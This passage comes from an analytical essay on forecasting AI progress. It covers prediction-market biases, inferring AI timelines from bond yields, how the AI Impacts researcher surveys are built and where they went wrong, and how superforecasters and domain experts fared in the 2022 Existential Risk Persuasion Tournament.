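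The bias towards long shots also appears in short-term contracts. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines purchases of Polymarket contracts priced below 10 cents. Taken together, these purchases lost money at every limit the study set on the scheduled closing date. When each market or each event counts equally, some samples show losses and others show gains, so a few heavily traded markets may account for much of the overall loss.

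There is only weak evidence that putting more money into thinly traded markets makes them more accurate. The Manifold essay found that most of the gain in accuracy came with the first 1,000 units of trading volume. Decker found no systematic tendency for larger markets to be more accurate, though people may simply trade more on questions that are harder to forecast. To account for this, he studied what happened after Polymarket traders won bets by luck. For instance, when two people bet on opposite sides of an election at even odds, the winner then puts more money into other markets they already follow, such as weather or basketball. This extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. Decker notes that the prospect of a bigger market could still persuade people to do more research.

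Large bets may even be less informative than small ones. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single-contract trades. The difference on Polymarket was smaller and not robust.

None of these slopes can safely correct the price of an AI contract. Le's last category groups all horizons of one month or more, so it cannot separate six weeks from three years. About half of the variation in slopes is estimation noise, and his model predicts poorly for any domain it was not fitted on. He compares Polymarket with Kalshi on sports, cryptocurrency and politics, leaving technology launches in an "other" group with celebrity events and meme markets.

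### Interest, play money and nearer events

Platforms can directly compensate traders for lost interest by paying interest on their positions. Kalshi and Polymarket both do this, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* If a platform pays as much as traders can earn elsewhere, the range of prices at which nobody trades disappears. If it pays 3% a year on the purchase price and traders can earn 4% elsewhere, the range for a ten-year contract shrinks from 32 cents to about 11 cents. Paying interest does not reduce the doubt about what a dollar will be worth after transformative AI.

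Play-money markets have the same problem, even though play money has no outside return. Ross Dawson's *Prediction markets*, a guide to the platforms, reports that Manifold ended an experiment with cash prizes in early 2026. Its currency, mana, still has other uses on the site. A trader who can earn 10% a year on short questions gives up more by holding a ten-year contract than an investor earning 4% does, and for that trader the range widens to 61 cents. A prediction poll avoids the problem because stating a probability ties up no money or mana.

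People also disagree about how much accuracy markets lose by using play money. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years, argues that they don't need real money and cites an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites analysis showing that real money improves accuracy in markets on subjects other than sports. If that is right, evidence from sports would make play-money markets look more accurate than they are on AI questions.

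A third remedy is to replace a distant question with one that settles sooner. On Manifold, traders can bet on whether Metaculus will at some point in 2026 estimate that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) will arrive before 2030. In late December 2025 the estimate was May 2033. The contract settles within a year, but it rewards traders for predicting changes in Metaculus's estimate, whether or not the estimate is right. Self-resolving markets, which settle on participants' own later forecasts, have the same weakness.

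Contracts on benchmarks settle on a measured result. They help forecast a distant milestone only if someone knows how the benchmark relates to it, which the price doesn't show. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* finds that the overlap between what people like to bet on and what readers need to know is greatest for questions that track risks, such as whether a US bank will fail by the end of January. Most debates about AI timelines involve much longer horizons.

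### The AI contracts people trade

Many AI contracts settle soon, which avoids the long-horizon problem. In June 2026 Coinbase's *Science and Technology Prediction Markets* listed contracts on which AI would be best at the end of the year, which model would be on top that week, when Anthropic would release its Mythos model, and whether a capability score would reach 1,525 or 1,550 before July. The longest had about half a year left. A distant date alone does not keep traders away, since a contract on the same page about whether the United States would confirm that aliens exist, with dates as late as January 2029, had drawn $51 million in trades.

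Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* collects more than 20 questions that close at the end of the year. By June, 248 people had traded about 62,000 mana across all of them. Mana is Manifold's currency, and each new user gets 1,000. The traders gave a 96% chance that METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, would report a time horizon above 20 hours. They gave a 99% chance to a score of at least 80% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and a 98.9% chance to the same score on its hardest tier. The previous December, the best scores were 40.7% on the easier tiers and 18.8% on the hardest.

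Near-certain prices in June are little evidence of foresight. Measuring foresight would require scoring prices from December, when the answers were still open, across many such questions. The million-question study's result for technology and Le's slopes cannot replace that test, because neither separates AI contracts from the rest.

Some contracts also depend on one person's rulings. The creator of the Manifold page promised to use their best judgement in ambiguous cases. One question was whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would remain available to free users. The creator forgot about a paid subscription and believed that it still was, then settled the question as "no" after a trader pointed out the mistake. The trader thought the question should have been void, since the model was no longer free when the year began. Another trader could not tell what evidence would count as "a significant advance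 in continual learning". A score based on such contracts would partly measure how well traders had guessed the creator's rulings.

### Reading AI timelines from interest rates

The bond market is much larger than any prediction market, and its prices cover several decades. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, uses those prices to infer a forecast of AI. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what traders know.

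Their argument starts from saving. People who expect to be far richer in future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, which raises interest rates. Economists usually write the relationship as

$$r = \rho + \theta g + h$$

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. The last term, *h*, is the yearly risk of extinction. If *θ* is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds eight percentage points to the interest rate.

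That assumes everyone is sure of the growth. Suppose instead that lenders see a probability *p* that a repayment due in *T* years will be worth nothing to them, because by then everyone is either extremely rich or dead. They need an extra yield of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

A 50% probability of transformative AI within 30 years would require an extra 2.3 percentage points of yield a year on a 30-year bond. The total inflation-adjusted yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.5% in early 2023, and Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. But a 10% probability would require only an extra 0.35 points, which changes in public borrowing or inflation risk could easily hide. Low yields are therefore much stronger evidence against a high probability of transformative AI in that period than against a low one.

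A common objection is that few bond traders have thought about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who has can bet on higher interest rates and profit as soon as others come to agree, well before the AI arrives. Like a long-dated contract sold before settlement, this bet makes money only if other people change their minds in time, and it can lose money for years while they don't.

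It is also unclear whether expecting transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, that means traders either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, which is hard to reconcile with the releases making them expect transformative AI sooner. But if AI growth goes mainly to the owners of capital, workers who expect their wages to fall might save more now, which would also lower yields. In that case, a low rate would be compatible with a short timeline.

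## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

Surveys let researchers state their expectations about AI directly, while inferring expectations from bond yields requires several economic assumptions. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times with almost the same questions.

In 2016 and 2022 the organisers invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 researchers. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Scott Alexander, 2023) reports a response rate of 21% for 2016. The rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

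Every round included two milestones that sound nearly identical. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor means that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions cover what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude roles such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates by which the pooled forecasts reached a 50% probability for each milestone.

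| Round | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation both became much earlier. Adding new conferences to the survey probably did not cause the shift, since the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two held very similar views to the whole sample. The 2023 forecast also included a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

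A fourth round followed in December 2024, and its report came out in September 2026. AI Impacts titled its summary *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which suggests that the forecast dates moved closer again.

### From three answers to one curve

In 2023, among the half of respondents who gave years for set probabilities, the median answers for high-level machine intelligence were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. To get a probability for every other year, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, whose curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. The probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

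$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \int_0^t x^{k-1} e^{-x/\theta}\, dx$$

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it over time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability come to 1. The analysts choose the *k* and *θ* that give the smallest squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \left(p_j - F(t_j)\right)^2$$

For a person who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, a curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years fits closely, giving probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those three points.

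The analysts then average all the curves for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. This date may not match any respondent's answer, though readers can easily mistake it for the median respondent's.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can always match two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the worst fits pass through two points and miss the third by a wide margin, and that the third is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, raising the odds more than 500-fold. The squared-gap rule causes this because, like the Brier score, it penalizes misplaced certainty only lightly. A logarithmic penalty avoids these extreme misfits.

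Little of this affects the pooled forecast, which barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points.

The choice between the median and the mean matters far more. In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years at a mean of 18% and a median of 10%. For full automation of labor within 50 years, the mean was 25% and the median was 10%. A minority giving high probabilities pulls the mean up in the early years, and a minority of doubters holds it down later. Opinion on full automation by 2080 or 2100 splits into a large group near 0% and another near 100%, so few respondents hold a view close to the mean.

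Averaging the years is unreliable because some respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for the time until a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

Adamczewski's preferred forecast makes three changes at once. It uses flexible curves, takes their median, and combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations.

| 2023 forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
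|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's calculation puts the 50% date for occupations in 2110, six years before the published one.)

The mean for occupations does not reach 80% until 2843, because it cannot do so while more than a fifth of respondents still give a probability near zero. The median is not affected by how far those respondents are from the rest, so it rises faster. The combined forecast goes from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for the mean forecast on tasks. This makes it look more confident, even though the individual forecasts are the same.

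The move from 2047 to 2073 probably comes mostly from including the occupations question. For the tasks question alone, the mean and median are close around the halfway point. Respondents who gave probabilities for set years put the chance within 40 years at a mean of 55% and a median of 50%.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or years. The analysis more firmly recommends showing how much the experts disagree, which a single date hides. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

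### How much the wording moves the date

The organisers chose at random who supplied years and who supplied probabilities. With groups this large, the two halves should roughly agree.

Researchers' forecasts depend on whether they are asked to supply years or probabilities. In 2023, those who supplied years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It has appeared in the same direction in all three rounds, and it affects narrower questions too. The median respondent who supplied probabilities gave a 50% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043, while about 85% of those who supplied years named an earlier date for a 50% chance.

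One possible cause is that asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% implies that there is such a year. Asking for the chance within the next ten years lets people answer 0%, and at least half of them did so for full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues do not know which version of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is much larger. The 50% date for full automation came 75 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence in 2016, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, and full automation should come at the same time or earlier.

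An earlier preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), discusses several explanations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that no major disruption would hold science back. Before the question about all occupations, people estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher could be automated, and named a job likely to be among the last to go, which may have changed their expectations. Some people may have considered physical work only when asked about jobs, and some may have estimated when AI would be adopted despite the instruction to consider feasibility. The survey results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

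When the questions differed in both ways, the answers were so far apart that they barely seem to concern the same technology. People asked for a number of years gave a median of 20 years until machines had a 50% chance of doing every task. People asked for a probability gave a median 10% chance that machines could do every job within 50 years.

The organisers also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At that pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, whereas respondents who were asked directly gave 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This calculation ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

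Pooling answers cannot correct this problem, because everyone who answers a question reads the same wording. With 2,778 respondents, the survey measures very precisely how researchers respond to each wording, but it doesn't show which wording produces more accurate forecasts. Adamczewski's estimate of 2073 combines two sets of answers and will be accurate only if their errors happen to offset each other.

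Definitions can also change slightly when others report the results. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is much easier to achieve than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a long wait from there to full automation would be unsurprising.

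### Scoring the task list

Nobody can score the forecasts of human-level AI yet, but the survey also covers narrower tasks, some of which AI has already mastered. In his 2023 essay, Alexander graded 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 rounds. The table shows the nine that he counted as achieved in both comparisons, with the median forecast date for a 50% chance of achieving each.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved |
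|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than those in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer factual questions with one short answer | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
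| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

Alexander judged the 2016 survey "just right". By his count, the experts expected six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

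On the nine tasks in the table, the 2016 survey's forecasts were wrong by an average of 2.2 years. The 2022 survey's forecasts were an average of 5.7 years too late, even though its respondents had six more years of evidence. The selection of tasks makes expectations of fast progress look more accurate than they were, because it leaves out laundry folding and StarCraft. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to master both by about 2021, but Alexander still counted them as unsolved in 2023.

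AI had already achieved three of the nine tasks when the 2022 respondents forecast them. A program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, and all three judges assessing the milestones agreed that this counted. The organisers kept the poker question so that the two surveys would match, and the new respondents put the milestone in 2027. They expected AI to write simple Python code and sort unfamiliar objects in 2025, though it had done both in 2021.

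Respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not include old achievements, and so read the tasks as harder than they were. But the judges found that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, so those five tasks were already feasible when respondents answered.

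Alexander reports that nine tasks came earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none came later. The absence of late tasks means little, because the earliest date in the 2022 list was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. The experts had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of coming so soon, whereas well-calibrated forecasts would produce about three such surprises among 32 tasks. ChatGPT accounts for five of the nine tasks, so these were not independent misses. The experts also predicted the order poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks AI solved.

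Alexander suggests that the same kind of expert did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, more or less regardless of the year in which they are asked. He compares this with Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about 30 years away. If AI masters a task in 2022, someone who always says "six years" will have been right in 2016 but will be off by about six years in 2022.

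The data partly support this. If respondents always placed milestones the same number of years away, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys. Of the 32 dates, 27 moved later, and the median shift was three years, halfway between no change and the full six years. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence, however, was about 2060 in both surveys.

Grading is subjective, which weakens the comparison a little. Alexander counts speech transcription and creating new camera angles from video as achieved when scoring the 2016 survey, but as unachieved when scoring the 2022 one. A respondent might also have pictured an AI winning a live poker tournament and thought that Pluribus fell short. Neither point accounts for the errors in the 2022 forecasts for tasks that ChatGPT achieved within months.

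After ChatGPT's release, researchers revised the task dates only modestly. Between 2022 and 2023, the average date for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier, although 11 of the dates moved later. The December 2024 round kept some very distant dates, including about 2054 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

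### What surveys offer despite this

Grace and colleagues think their survey is worth running, but they do not present their respondents as reliable forecasters. They point out that the answers vary so widely that most must be far from the truth, and that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly.

The organisers of the AI Impacts survey write to every author they can reach at the chosen venues, which avoids the hand-picking of experts that a small panel requires. To reduce bias further, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and many respondents received $50, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may still attract researchers who are optimistic about the field.

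The measured differences in participation are fairly small. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, but they make up only around a tenth of the researchers. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than other respondents, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the results. That lessens the concern about bias, but it also means that most respondents were answering a question they had seldom considered, which may make their forecasts less accurate and may explain why the wording affects their answers so much.

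The survey's greatest strength is probably that it repeats the same wording in each round. If a question leads people to answer 20 years too late every time, the dates are wrong, but the change between rounds can still be informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for both kinds of human-level AI moved earlier. Among respondents who gave years, the change was statistically significant (p = 0.0001 for tasks and p = 0.005 for occupations). A reader who distrusts the forecasts of 2047 and 2116 can still conclude that researchers' expectations shifted sharply in 14 months.

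Alexander's analysis limits what we can conclude from the forecast dates alone. If people tend to say an event is a fixed number of years away, their dates will move later even without bad news, and a date that stays the same may reflect some good news. Comparing the number of years as well as the dates helps. The forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

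Surveys also record what researchers believe, which matters even when the beliefs are poor forecasts. AI Impacts notes that people often used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about human extinction. In the first three rounds, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome that bad at 5% or more, and the median was the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject. These answers refute that claim, though they don't show that the chance is 5%.

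The alternatives to surveys also have problems. Grace and colleagues list formal models of when human-level or transformative AI will arrive, with median dates ranging from 2052 to beyond 3000. The models forecast somewhat different milestones, and their results depend on assumptions that people still have to guess.

The survey cannot provide a track record for each person. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, so organisers could score the earlier answers of only a few people and use those scores to weight their forecasts. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer repeated rounds of questions.

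## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and domain experts

Contests with prizes and dated questions can give forecasters track records, which surveys don't. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started an AI forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best AI score on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems without multiple-choice answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

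The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected AI to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and AI reached 68%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reported that both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at recognising actions in video, and somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

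Bad luck and the forecasting platform's limits explain part of the miss. Minerva, the Google model that set the MATH record, came out on the day the question settled. Had it come out a day later, the record would have been near 7%. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, and AI reached that score in 2022.

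### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation). About 32 of the experts specialised in AI.

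According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts, participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the two sides argued and forecast again. After a fourth stage, forecasts closed on 31 October. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on 59 questions, which the Institute now counts as 172, apparently because many of them covered several dates.

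The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On questions about events too far off to check, they scored people partly on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, most of all about AI, and that neither group persuaded the other to change its views materially in four months. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was higher.

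### The AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. Those 38 covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

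| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average of these and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Presumably each figure is the probability of progress at least as fast as what happened. If so, an average of 24.6% is a smaller error than it looks. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the figure is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, so it should average 50% over many questions. The experts underestimated progress on all four questions, but only the Olympiad result fell outside the middle 80% of their distribution, compared with three of the four results for the superforecasters.

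How surprising that is depends on how closely the results are related. If the four were independent, the chance that a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would add up to *s* or less, for any *s* up to 1, is

$$P = \frac{s^4}{24}$$

The superforecasters' figures add up to 0.389 and the experts' to 0.985. If the results were independent, these sums would give chances of about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 25. But they were not independent, because the same few years of progress in language models produced them all. If they were perfectly correlated, they would count as a single result, and the chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. The true chances lie somewhere between, so these questions give fairly good evidence that the superforecasters expected progress too late, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

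Forecasts of spending on AI show the same pattern. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million to train.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) had found the same difference between the groups before the questions settled. The XPT had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt used Metaculus' newer forecast, which drew on an extra year of data, in place of the results. Forecasters should expect results above their own 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were about 15% and 30%.

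Steinhardt also scored his own forecasts and those of Metaculus, made in July 2022 for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged the Metaculus forecasts about as good as his own, followed by those of the XPT experts, the XPT superforecasters and, last, Hypermind. Metaculus, an open prediction poll, thus seems to have done better than either of the tournament's selected groups, but the comparison covered only two benchmarks and had to mix different dates.

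### Level overall, far apart on AI

Superforecasters and domain experts were nearly equal in accuracy over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which is not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

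A large deficit on a few questions can vanish in an average over many. Suppose each of the four AI results counts as a yes/no event with a Brier score. The superforecasters would average 0.82 on them and the experts 0.58. Spread over 38 questions, that lead is worth only 0.025, and the superforecasters could cancel it by scoring 0.028 better on each of the other 34. (The Institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, so this is only an illustration.)

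The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about climate technology, where progress was slow, and less accurate about AI, where it was fast. The same caution could explain both results, even if the superforecasters had no particular weakness in forecasting AI.

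Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that forecasts no change and one that extrapolates the past rate of change. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

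Trend extrapolation takes almost no effort, so if a tournament that requires dozens of hours of work per person is only as accurate, the organisers need another reason to run it. But the XPT result covers all subjects together, so it doesn't establish that extrapolation does better on AI.

There also isn't always a single trend to extrapolate. By July 2022, the MATH record had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in about 11 months. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% around mid-2023. A straight line in log odds, which can never pass 100%, gives about 95% for June 2023. The actual record that month was 69.6%. Someone who drew either line the day before Minerva came out would have forecast almost no progress. The method needs a longer history of results than a new benchmark has, and the forecaster still has to choose a scale and a starting date.

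Even a forecaster who trusts trends can get both choices wrong. Todd thinks his forecasts from early 2025 were too slow. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He was also unsure whether AI would keep to the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, and often forecast halfway between them, but AI kept to the faster trend.

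### Why the superforecasters missed

One explanation is that forecasters who spend years on short-term questions learn to expect little change. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that this habit earns good scores until something big happens. In his example, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years on average to occur, and until then forecasters who say 0% score better than those who say 2%.

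The Brier score is slow to correct this. In each year without a catastrophe, a forecaster who says 2% scores 0.0004 and one who says 0% scores zero. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, their totals are 0.98 and 1.00, so the better forecaster trails for 49 years and then leads by only 0.02. Selecting superforecasters by their Brier scores on short-term questions therefore does little to favour people who take rare, large changes seriously.

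Superforecasters usually start from base rates, which can mislead in a similar way. AI had a long history of inflated promises, and several participants remember colleagues who dismissed the advances of 2022 as more hype. That was a reasonable inference for someone who knew the field only from headlines, because judging whether the latest result differs from earlier disappointments takes some technical knowledge.

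The superforecasters' first-stage MATH forecasts suggest that many lacked this knowledge. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva scored around when these forecasts were due. Steinhardt acknowledges that the superforecasters may have run out of time, and that the experts may simply have heard about Minerva. After three months of discussion, the superforecasters raised their forecasts, but these were still too low.

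Knowledge of the field can't fully explain the difference, because people who had plenty of it also expected progress too late. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 thought AI was years away from doing tasks that ChatGPT could do within months. Steinhardt argued in 2022 that the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, and concluded that the forecasters weren't missing some obvious specialist skill. A year later he thought the opposite about the XPT's experts. He guesses that effort partly explains the change, since his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas the XPT experts made formal forecasts for a small reward. Experts who are willing to put forecasts on record may also forecast better than those who aren't.

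*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* oversimplifies this by saying that machine learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Steinhardt had no registered forecasts from researchers in the first year, and the second year's evidence came from his own two forecasts and from XPT questions that had not yet resolved. Nobody therefore measured whether the same researchers improved.

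Selection effects in both groups complicate the comparison. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the experts' lead may therefore come from a prior belief in fast progress rather than from technical knowledge, though that belief did turn out to be closer to the truth. Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, notes that his group expects far more from AI than the superforecasters in the XPT did, so superforecasters don't all share one view of AI.

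Another defence is that a forecast frozen for years is a poor test of people whose skill lies in updating. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, makes this complaint about a comparison between AI systems and superforecasters who had worked mostly alone in July 2024. The XPT gave people months of discussion, so only the point about updating applies to it. Its forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and anyone free to revise them in 2023 would surely have raised them. But the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts closed on the same day, so this cannot explain the gap between the groups. Later revisions would also come too late for someone who has to plan two years ahead.

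Crowds may also have no general problem forecasting AI. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving checked where each result in a Metaculus tournament on AI fell in the crowd's predicted distribution. Across all the questions, the results were spread about evenly, as they should be for a well-calibrated crowd, with no sign of a bias towards fast or slow progress. Forecasts made two years ahead were not clearly less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. A test like this can miss a modest bias, but it counts against the idea that every crowd always expects AI progress too late.

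More recent experience makes the XPT's ordering look less like a fluke of its few related questions. Todd finds the same ordering in the 18 months to October 2026, with superforecasters underestimating progress most and AI experts less. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, though he adds that some experts deny there is a problem.

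### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The organisers had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. If the participants who were right about 2024 had mostly agreed about 2100, that would have been a reason to favour their view, but they did not agree. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the settled questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. For every risk it examined, the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero and not statistically significant.

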